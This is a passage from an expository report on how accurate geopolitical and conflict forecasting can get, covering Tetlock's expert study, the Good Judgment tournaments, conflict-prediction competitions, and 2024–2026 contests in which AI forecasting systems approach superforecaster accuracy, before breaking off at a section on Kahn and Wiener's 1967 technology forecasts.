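Most questions in geopolitical forecasting come up only once, such as whether a particular president will lose power this year. Meteorologists and economists, by contrast, have predicted and scored the weather map and the growth rate for decades. Because geopolitical questions change from year to year, an average Brier score can improve just because the new ones are easier. So nobody can plot skill in geopolitical forecasting against 40 years of effort, as Thompson and colleagues did for weather.

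Researchers can instead run experiments in which they give two groups the same questions at the same time, put more effort into one group and compare the scores. The difference shows what the extra effort adds, however hard the questions are.

### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test from the 1980s to 2003 and described it in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He collected more than 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. Each expert answered questions about countries inside and outside their speciality, typically whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay about the same over the next five years. Because the possible answers were fixed in advance, Tetlock could compare the experts with a baseline that gives each of three answers a one-third chance,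 and with rules that extrapolate from past frequencies or recent trends.

Specialists were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields, and Tetlock found no area in which people clearly beat even crude extrapolation. Doctorates, years of experience and access to classified information made little difference. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the study did not show that experts did no better than the chimp, though popular accounts often say it did.

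Tetlock's study suggests that specialised knowledge built up over a career adds little accuracy. But he observed these experts without changing how they worked, so the study could not show whether training forecasters, organising them differently or picking the best would improve forecasts.

### The Good Judgment experiments

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US intelligence research agency, funded forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015 under a programme called ACE, in which five university groups competed. According to Satopää's lecture *Bias, Information, Noise* (2023), the tournaments drew more than 20,000 forecasters, who made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, ran experiments as part of its entry.

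*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years of the tournament, which covered 199 questions. A typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in a team. Some of those working alone could see the distribution of other people's forecasts.

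The probability training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Teams had up to 25 members in the first year and 15 in the second. Members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning on a website. At the end of the first year the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, in five elite teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. Researchers now often use superforecasters as the human benchmark for AI forecasters.

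The table gives average Brier scores for forecasts made at different points while a question was open. Each score is half the published one, which was on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Condition | Year 1, middle two weeks | Year 2, first week | Year 2, middle two weeks | Year 2, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.200 | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.180 | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
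| Team, no training | 0.165 | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, probability training | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | – | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

In the middle of the period a question was open, training cut the error of people working alone by 10% in the first year and 8% in the second. Working in a team cut it by about 18% in both years, and training and teamwork together cut it by 25% in the first year and 28% in the second. Superforecasters had about half the error of untrained people working alone. In their first week on a question, they were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in the last week. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, so superforecasters reached the same accuracy weeks or months earlier.

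These are raw averages, and forecasters could choose which questions to answer. When Mellers and colleagues compared people only with others who had answered the same question, the conditions ranked in the same order. People who could see others' forecasts but not talk to them ranked between the teams and those working alone.

The gains from training and teams lasted but barely grew. A lesson of only 45 minutes still helped eight to ten months later. A second year of practice widened the gap between trained teams and untrained individuals only slightly, from 0.050 to 0.055. The project's overall lead grew more. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the other university teams. This growth probably came from selection and statistics,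 since the second year was the first with elite teams and the project kept refining the way it combined forecasts.

### What selection adds

Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reported that the 60 top performers from the first year did not fall back towards the average in either of the next two years, which they should have done if luck had produced their scores. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* likewise found that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and that people with higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds were better forecasters.

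But the superforecasters' lead cannot be credited to selection alone. They worked with other excellent forecasters, had a flattering title and put in far more work, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. The researchers put all the top performers into elite teams and left none working alone for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from talent and how much from the new surroundings. Updating their forecasts more often cannot be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters were already well ahead in the first week.

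Each further gain from selection also requires a much larger pool of forecasters. If skill follows a bell curve and past scores measure it perfectly, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A group of the same size from a pool ten times larger would be the top 0.2%, who average 3.2. Another tenfold increase raises this only to 3.8. Real scores are partly luck, so the actual gains would be smaller.

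The volunteers were an unusual group. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 64% had some postgraduate training, and each took about two hours of tests to get in. They were paid the same whether or not they were accurate. Random assignment makes the comparisons among them fair, but the results may not carry over to busy officials, who might gain less from the same training because they have less time, or more because poor scores would have consequences for them.

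### How the forecasters compare with a baseline

Beating an untrained volunteer is a modest achievement if a simple rule can do the same. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in a paper also titled *Bias, Information, Noise*, report scores that can be compared with those of such a rule. They used yes-or-no questions that were open for at most 180 days, arranged them so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, and scored forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. Change happened in about 20% of the 140 questions that superforecasters answered.

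Someone who always predicted no change would have scored 0.20, and someone who always gave change a 20% chance would have scored 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Both scores are baselines in the table.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against "no change" | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.19 | 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Regular team, trained | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

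The base-rate baseline has an unfair advantage, since nobody knew beforehand that the rate would be 20%. Even so, the typical untrained volunteer, who had a degree and an interest in world affairs, did barely better than a forecast that nothing would happen, which agrees with Tetlock's earlier finding about experts. Training and teamwork raised ordinary forecasters slightly above the baseline, and only the superforecasters were far above it.

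The groups' scores depended partly on which questions IARPA chose. It wanted a wide mix, from bond yields to Ebola to the Syrian civil war, and every question needed a precise answer within months. More questions with near-certain answers would have improved everyone's scores, and a set of closely balanced questions would have shrunk the superforecasters' lead. The ranking of the groups would probably generalize better to other questions than the size of the gaps between them.

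### Less noise, less bias, more information

Satopää and colleagues also asked why the better groups were better. They divided a forecaster's error into bias, missing information and noise, and illustrated these with a game in which forecasters estimate the chance that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 25%. One who sees the first toss can say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation reflects real information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also moves between 0% and 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

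In the model, an event happens if the sum of all the signals that bear on it, $Z^*$, is above zero. The forecaster perceives a version of this sum, $Z$, and the two follow bell curves:

$$Z^* \sim N(m,\,1), \qquad Z \sim N(m + b,\; \gamma + \delta), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(Z, Z^*) = \gamma$$

Here $m$ sets how often such events happen and $b$ is the bias. Information, $\gamma$, runs from 0 for a forecaster who knows nothing to 1 for one who knows everything. Noise, $\delta$, is the variation in $Z$ that is unrelated to the truth. The model assumes that forecasters do not know about their bias and noise, since they would otherwise correct for them.

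The researchers fitted this model to the Good Judgment data and calculated how much each component contributed to each improvement. The table gives the contributions as a percentage of the less accurate group's expected Brier score.

| Improvement | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
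| From trained teams to superforecasters | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| From untrained individuals to superforecasters | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

Noise reduction was the largest part of every improvement, and nearly all of the gain from training. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to remove biases and had thought superforecasters noticed clues that others miss. The superforecasters' discipline seems to have mattered more than their ability to notice such clues.

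The result is surprising partly because bias in the model means only a general tendency to give change too high or too low a probability. Overconfidence, meaning probabilities too close to 0% or 100%, counts as noise, although many psychologists would call it a bias and the training explicitly warned against it. Overconfidence was also common. When forecasters said they were 100% certain in the early days of a question, they were right only about 70% of the time.

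### Why gains from noise reduction run out

Noise can fall to zero but no further, so a method that works by reducing it has a limit. The arithmetic of averaging shows how quickly the gains shrink. Suppose that each of $n$ forecasters sees the same evidence and would reach the same forecast if perfectly consistent, but each adds an independent random error with variance $v$. The expected Brier score of their average is

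$$B + \frac{v}{n}$$

where $B$ is the score of the perfectly consistent forecast. With $B$ = 0.14 and $v$ = 0.05, one forecaster scores 0.19 and the average of ten scores 0.145. A hundred forecasters score 0.1405, so the last 90 people add almost nothing. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging does in fact work almost entirely by reducing noise.

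Other ways of combining forecasts can also gather information that is spread among many people. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm gave more weight to some forecasters than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. The last step, called extremising, can look reckless, but there is a reason for it. Suppose that two people start from 50% and each learns a different, independent fact that moves them to 70%. Each fact multiplies the odds by 7/3, so someone who knew both would have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84%, while the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. A common formula for the correction is

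$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

and with $a = 2$ it turns 70% into 84%. If both people had learned the same fact, 70% would have been right and extremising would do harm. The best value of $a$ therefore depends on how much forecasters' information overlaps.

The fitted model suggests that reducing noise further could have added little accuracy by the end of the tournament. The noise estimate falls from 1.02 for untrained individuals to 0.28 for superforecasters, and the information estimate rises from 0.32 to 0.60. With these estimates, the model gives expected Brier scores of about 0.25 for the untrained individuals and 0.13 for the superforecasters. Superforecasters with the same information but no bias or noise would score about 0.10. The project had therefore improved the expected score by about 0.12, and removing the remaining bias and noise would improve it by only another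 0.03. The actual scores were lower, at 0.19 and 0.08, so the model does not fit perfectly and the proportions are more informative than the levels.

Beyond that point, forecasters can improve only by learning more, and some of the information they need does not exist yet. A tournament question in September 2011 was whether government forces in the South or East China Sea would be involved in a lethal confrontation, defined as one that killed at least one civilian, by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate for such events in other four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without one. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the answer became yes. The trained teams had reasoned well, but they scored 0.72 on this question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone, because nobody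 could have known about the stabbing in advance.

### How accuracy falls with lead time

Nearly all of this evidence concerns forecasts made less than six months ahead. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published a chart from an unpublished Good Judgment report that covers slightly longer lead times. It shows how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly at longer lead times.

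The chart supports that only weakly, because few of the tournament's questions stayed open for a year. Questions with deadlines also become easier as the deadline approaches, even if forecasters gain no insight. Suppose a coup has a 2% chance of happening each month. The chance of one within a year is 21.5%, and the best forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.17. After 11 months without a coup, the chance of one in the remaining month is 2%, and the expected score is 0.02. The same effect explains some of the improvement between the first and last weeks in the Good Judgment data.

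Tetlock has written that the accuracy of experts in the 2005 study "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the book's figures and found a smaller decline than that phrase had led him to expect. Tetlock had also asked small groups, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some questions with much longer deadlines. By 2022, he and his colleagues could score the answers.

Forecasters estimated the chances of events within 5, 10 and 25 years. One set of questions was about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test. The other, used only in 1997, was about changes to national borders through secession, war or negotiation. The table gives average Brier scores over all three lead times. The baseline forecast is always the overall frequency of change, which again nobody knew beforehand.

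| Questions | Forecasters | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.56 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.25 |
| Borders | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.24 |
| Borders | Others | 0.092 | 0.28 |

Specialist knowledge improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. The Brier score also rose faster with lead time for borders, by 0.005 a year against 0.002 for nuclear weapons. Part of that rise occurred because more borders change in 25 years than in five, which raises the baseline score. Over 25 years, borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, so the baseline scored 0.174. The forecasters did slightly better, scoring about 0.15, a skill of roughly 0.14.

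The nuclear result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea crossed the nuclear threshold in the period, and most of the specialists' advantage comes from giving them higher chances than other countries. Tetlock and colleagues also say they picked subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, though they dropped countries such as Iceland that would have made the task too easy. The results therefore show that some long-range skill is possible, but not that it is common.

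The scores also depend on whether disasters happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, against 13% for the others, so they scored better when none occurred. They would have scored worse if one had broken out by 2007, so this single outcome cannot show which group judged the risk better.

Some of the errors looked avoidable. If an event has a constant 10% chance in each five-year period, the chance over ten years is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, and over 25 years it is $1 - 0.9^5 = 41\%$. Forecasters who gave a five-year chance of 10% or more tended to raise it too little for the longer periods. Specialists on nuclear weapons came closest to the formula. They had spent only about a minute on each country, and a short lesson in compounding might have helped the rest. Averaging the forecasts helped most at 25 years, which suggests that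 much of the disagreement over that period was noise.

### Competitions to forecast armed conflict

Researchers who forecast wars work with a more consistent question. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counts deaths in armed conflicts, and the VIEWS project, run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo and Uppsala University, regularly publishes forecasts of these numbers. VIEWS has also run two competitions in which teams made forecasts for future months, so nobody could tune a model to the answers.

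The first competition asked for forecasts of changes in the number of conflict deaths in Africa from October 2020 to March 2021 (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022, *United they stand*). It attracted 15 teams (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022, *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition*). In PRIO's summary, the organisers concluded that models could predict these changes better than a baseline some months ahead, though they expected accuracy to be limited because conflicts are inherently uncertain. A simple combination of the entries was more accurate than the average entry. But Vestby, Brandsch and colleagues (2022) report in *Predicting (de-)Escalation of Sub-National Violence Using Gradient Boosting* that their machine-learning model for small areas had a slightly larger mean squared error than the VIEWS baseline model.

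Such forecasts are hard to score. Most places have no deaths in most months, so a forecast of no change is nearly always close, and a few sudden escalations account for most of the squared error. As with recessions, a single number also doesn't show the risk of a rare disaster. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, and otherwise none, becomes a forecast of ten. The organisers therefore added scores to the first competition that penalise getting the direction of change wrong, and asked for full probability distributions in the second.

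Thirteen teams entered 24 models in the second competition, which covered July 2024 to June 2025. The organisers included their own benchmarks. One of them, Conflictology, uses a place's recent death tolls as the range of what might come next, much as a climatology forecast uses past weather. In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and smaller areas. A statistical model by the researchers Randahl and Vegelius was close behind it for countries.

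This result was partial, with several months still to run, and a few large wars can decide such rankings. Still, it resembles the record of year-ahead economic forecasts, where the average of the past was hard to beat. Wars that are killing many people now will usually still be killing many in six months, and a forecast based on the recent death toll already accounts for that. Planners want to know where a new war will start, and the teams' extra variables and methods had not yet improved predictions of that enough to beat a simple rule.

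The two rounds also don't show whether conflict forecasters are improving, because the organisers changed the target from changes in deaths to distributions of deaths, along with the scores and benchmarks. These changes were sensible, but a benchmark that gives a range of outcomes is harder to beat than a forecast of no change, so a later team could be better than an earlier one and still rank below the benchmark. The US National Hurricane Center can track its skill over decades partly because it keeps comparing its forecasts with the same simple model.

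A third contest is under way. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026) describes a challenge from Canada's Department of National Defence and armed forces, with VIEWS as technical partner. Teams forecast conflict deaths and supply machine-generated explanations of their models' forecasts. Running Conflictology on the same months would link this contest to the previous round.

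## Live contests between people and AI forecasters

Since 2024, researchers have run contests in which AI systems and skilled people forecast the same kinds of events before they happen. These contests also test whether the best human forecasters are already close to the lowest error possible. If they are, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving, whereas if AI systems become far more accurate, the best people still had a lot of room to improve.

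An AI system that clearly beat superforecasters would prove that more accurate forecasts are possible, but one that levelled off at their accuracy would be weaker evidence of a ceiling, because language models learn from human writing and read the same news as human forecasters. Both could be stuck at the practical limit of the same methods, as hurricane forecasters seem to have been around 2016.

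### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is a continuing contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock. Each round has 500 questions. The research group Epoch AI notes that no model can have seen the answers in its training data, because nobody knows them yet. Half the questions are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

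The institute reports accuracy on a scale called the Brier Index, where *B* is the Brier score:

$$\text{index} = 100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$$

Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect foresight gives 100.

The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while AI systems answer new questions in every round. To compare them on market questions, the institute subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the Brier score, then adds back the average difficulty of all market questions. The estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. On the 57 market questions from their round that had settled by August 2026, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market scored 0.100. Adding the difference of −0.017 to the average difficulty, which was then 0.077, gives 0.060, or an index of 75.6.

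### The July 2026 result

Superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models in October 2025, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Extending the trend, the paper projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

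AI systems seem to have reached parity with superforecasters a little early. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard.

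Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the best AI system had an index of 68.8, compared with 68.9 for superforecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. These indexes convert to Brier scores of about 0.10 for the superforecasters and 0.14 for ordinary people.

An AI system that is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters may still not be equally accurate. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%, so a real but modest gap could easily have gone undetected.

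The comparison also depends on human forecasts that are more than two years old. The Forecasting Research Institute says its statistical link between the two sets of questions becomes less reliable over time. Published scores can also change when the forecasts stay the same. In April 2026 Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the index for the same human forecasts had fallen to 75.6, because newer questions had raised the average difficulty that the institute adds back into the scores.

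Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, also objected in *Not So Fast* that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Teams were more accurate than individuals in the Good Judgment experiments, so the benchmark probably understates what superforecasters can do. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results pointed out that the human score is the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. That advantage matters less against Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

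The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In October Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and no results had appeared by early December.

### Can anyone beat the market price?

ForecastBench gives entrants the market price of each market question as it stood ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting those prices unchanged as forecasts would have earned an index of about 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better.

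Dominus also compared each of 527 entries with the market. 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would have been significantly more accurate than the market if tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand.

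This test uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, which had a Brier score of 0.077. It is slightly harder than a comparison with the older price that entrants saw, which scored 0.084. The superforecasters still had a skill of 1 − 0.083/0.100 = 0.17 against the due-date price. Market prices therefore probably contain some avoidable error, although 57 questions are too few to show how much.

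The market price makes it harder to tell how much AI systems contribute on their own. When the institute's simple models weren't given the price, their median index on market questions was 51.5, hardly better than always saying 50%. When they were given it, their median rose to 68.1, still lower than if they had copied the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the price does not prove copying, and that people used the price too. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

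### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison. It gives the same new questions to many bots and to ten "Pro Forecasters", whom it chooses for their records on the site. In spring 2026 the two groups had 99 questions in common that resolved within a few months. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' answers.

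Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten Pros, and separately those of the ten bots that did best on other questions. If the bot team gave a probability of $p_b$ to what turned out to happen and the Pro team gave $p_h$, the bots' score is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_b}{p_h}\right)$$

The table combines results from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate. If the Pros gave an event 80%, the bots gave it 70%, and it happened, the bots score −13. The last column converts each average score into how much less probability the bots typically gave to the true outcome.

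| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11% lower |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 9% lower |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16% lower |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero | 0.3% lower |

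The Pros came out ahead in every contest, but their lead in 2026 was far too small to be statistically significant. The bots made no visible progress through the first four contests, then closed almost the whole gap within a year. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

These results are better evidence of parity than ForecastBench's, because the people worked as a team and answered the same questions at the same time as the bots. The bots may have had a small advantage in using news from the final hours. In spring they beat the Pros on numerical questions and lost on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, but there were few questions of each type.

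The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions a season, has had similar results. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that people took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading it and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now compares these tournaments to exhibition matches. Luck plays a large part in them. When Alexander checked the summer standings in July, only two of the people and two of the bots from the spring top ten were still there. The autumn cup opened in August and runs until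 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

### What extra effort buys a bot

Researchers can study returns to effort more closely with bots than with human forecasters, because bot developers can count hours, model calls and dollars. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 developers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Development time barely correlated with score (r = 0.08), accounting for less than 1% of the variation. The top ten included a bot built in less than 40 hours and another that took more than four months of full-time work.

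Developers who won nothing had mostly spent very little time, and everyone who reported more than 80 hours won a prize. Three quarters of the respondents were prizewinners, so the survey covered a narrow range of ability, which tends to weaken any correlation. The returns to a developer's time seem to start high and fall quickly.

Developers gained more from scaffolding, the program around a model that makes it search, gather evidence and combine several forecasts. The five best scaffolded bots beat a plain version of the same model by 5 to 11 points per question. The underlying models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of model progress, with a range of six to twelve. This estimate is probably a little high because Metaculus chose the five bots after seeing the scores. But scaffolding has since become more important. The best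 bot with a single prompt finished second of 96 in the April–June 2025 tournament, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

Winners in the autumn survey also made about 28 model calls per question, against 7 for the others. The top 15 winners spent about $1.40 per question and the lower half about $0.50. Better developers may simply be more willing to pay for extra calls, but Metaculus ran a cleaner test in spring. It gave eight models the same prompt and research, and compared a standard version of each with one that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version won all eight times. The chance of this happening by luck would be 1 in 256 if the pairs were independent, but they were not fully independent because every pair answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, the average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

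Adding bots to a team improved its forecasts only up to about ten bots. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, teams of two to ten scored about −2, and larger teams did worse. In summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.1, compared with −0.26 for the ten best. Averaging reduces noise, but here each added bot was less accurate than the ones before.

Effort has also made good forecasts far cheaper. Alexander (2026) paid $8 for an AI forecast that took five minutes, and notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. The founder of one AI forecasting company told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Low cost and speed could explain that gain, since a bot that is no more accurate than a good human trader can still make much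 more money by checking hundreds of markets a week.

### Have people already reached the ceiling?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that irreducible error is high in this field and that people are already close to it. So far, no AI system has beaten a team of top forecasters by a statistically clear margin in these contests, which fits the prediction.

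But there are reasons to think that people have not reached the limit of accuracy. Satopää and colleagues estimated that even superforecasters' predictions still contained some bias and noise, so an AI system could gain a little by being more consistent. It could also avoid some errors by using available information that people overlook. De Neufville describes how Preseen's system read election results in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, from official documents, and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans.

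Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction is also hard to test, because they allow the human forecasters to use simple automated tools and do not say how large a lead would be meaningful. Top forecasters already use AI to find information, so they will improve along with the bots.

Alexander expects the contests to give a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two. Whether they can depends on the size of the lead. The spring contest, with 99 questions, measured the gap between the teams to within about 3.6 points either way. Three seasons a year would provide roughly 300 questions and narrow this to about 2.1 points. If the bots kept gaining 0.9 points a month, they would be about 11 points ahead after a year, and the contests would easily show it. A true lead of one point would take about 1,300 questions to detect, or more than four years at 300 questions a year. The contests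 can therefore soon show whether the bots are still gaining, but if the bots have leveled off, it would take years to tell whether they are equal to people or slightly better.

### The argument from sports and films

Another argument for a ceiling comes from a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and others, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues, measured by root-mean-square error. Reeves suggests that the simple models may already be close to the best possible forecasts, and that AI will therefore not get far beyond top humans. On the skill score used for weather forecasts, with the simple models as the baseline, the markets scored 1 − 0.97² = 0.06 on sports and 0.12 on films.

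In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that sports are designed to be unpredictable. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players to keep teams evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with a known winner. The simple models were also good. The film model already used the number of screens a film would open on and how often people had searched for it online, which is enough to tell a blockbuster from a small independent film.

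The 2010 study had already addressed the point about sports by repeating its analysis on American football games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which made up 37% of the data. A model that knew only which team was at home had an RMSE of 15.1 points. Adding the teams' past results reduced it to 13.5, and the best market reached 13.0. So even in lopsided games, the market was only slightly more accurate than a model based on the teams' records. Alexander also had an AI system repeat the study on recent sports markets. It found about the same small advantage despite much heavier trading, though he could not vouch for its work.

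Reeves's conclusion looks fairly strong for sports but does not carry over as easily to world events. Alexander calculates that sports markets improved on a forecast of 50% for every game by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's Pros improve on it by 0.13. Part of this difference comes from the mix of questions. In spring 2026 only a third of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, so always saying 33% would have scored 0.22, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Even without that 0.03, the Pros' improvement is more than twice that of the sports markets.

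The study also can't show how accurate forecasts could get, even for sports, because two methods that rely on much the same public information will often have similar errors whether or not a third method could do better.

### Estimating how much room is left

Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top human forecasters. He estimates how far on a Metaculus scale where the Pros score about 35 and perfect foresight would score about 100. He gives three "anchors", each based on the assumption that AI's eventual lead over people will match some past advance.

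| Assumed size of AI's lead | Score at the ceiling | Forecast for an event that will happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The markets' lead over simple models in the 2010 study | 56 | 54% |
| The lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over the best human players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander admits that these calculations are rough, and the evidence behind them is weak. The first applies a result from sports and films to geopolitics, although he argues that sports are a special case. The second relies on Samotsvety's own record of its forecasts, which puts the team at about 50 on the scale. One of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 was more realistic, which would reduce the team's lead over the Pros from 15 points to 5 and the ceiling from 65 to 45. The chess anchor is a multiple of the same lead, so it would fall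 too.

Chess is also a doubtful comparison because both players can see the whole board and chance plays no part, so better reasoning can keep improving play until it is perfect. Chess shows that the best people can fall far short of the best possible reasoning, but in forecasting some error is irreducible, which limits the gains from better reasoning.

Even the highest anchor implies modest gains on a single question. If an event happens, raising its forecast from 50% to 62% lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.14, while raising it to 54% lowers the score only to 0.21. Those gains would still be useful to someone who makes many decisions, and very valuable to a trader.

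Forecasts may have more room to improve on questions that the contests leave out. Planners often want conditional forecasts, such as how a policy would change the crime rate. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, Alexander reported that experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions.

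The institute is now studying these questions with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play the game forward many times to see how often each outcome follows. They could then compare a forecaster's probability with the true one to measure directly how much of the error was avoidable.

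## Old technology forecasts scored after the fact

Several researchers have checked which technology forecasts published in past decades came true. Most of these forecasts rested on judgment, such as a panel's opinion, a think tank's scenarios or one writer's guess. The success rates range from under 10% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the scoring rules.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

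In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. These included the pervasive use of computers in business and human hibernation lasting months or years.

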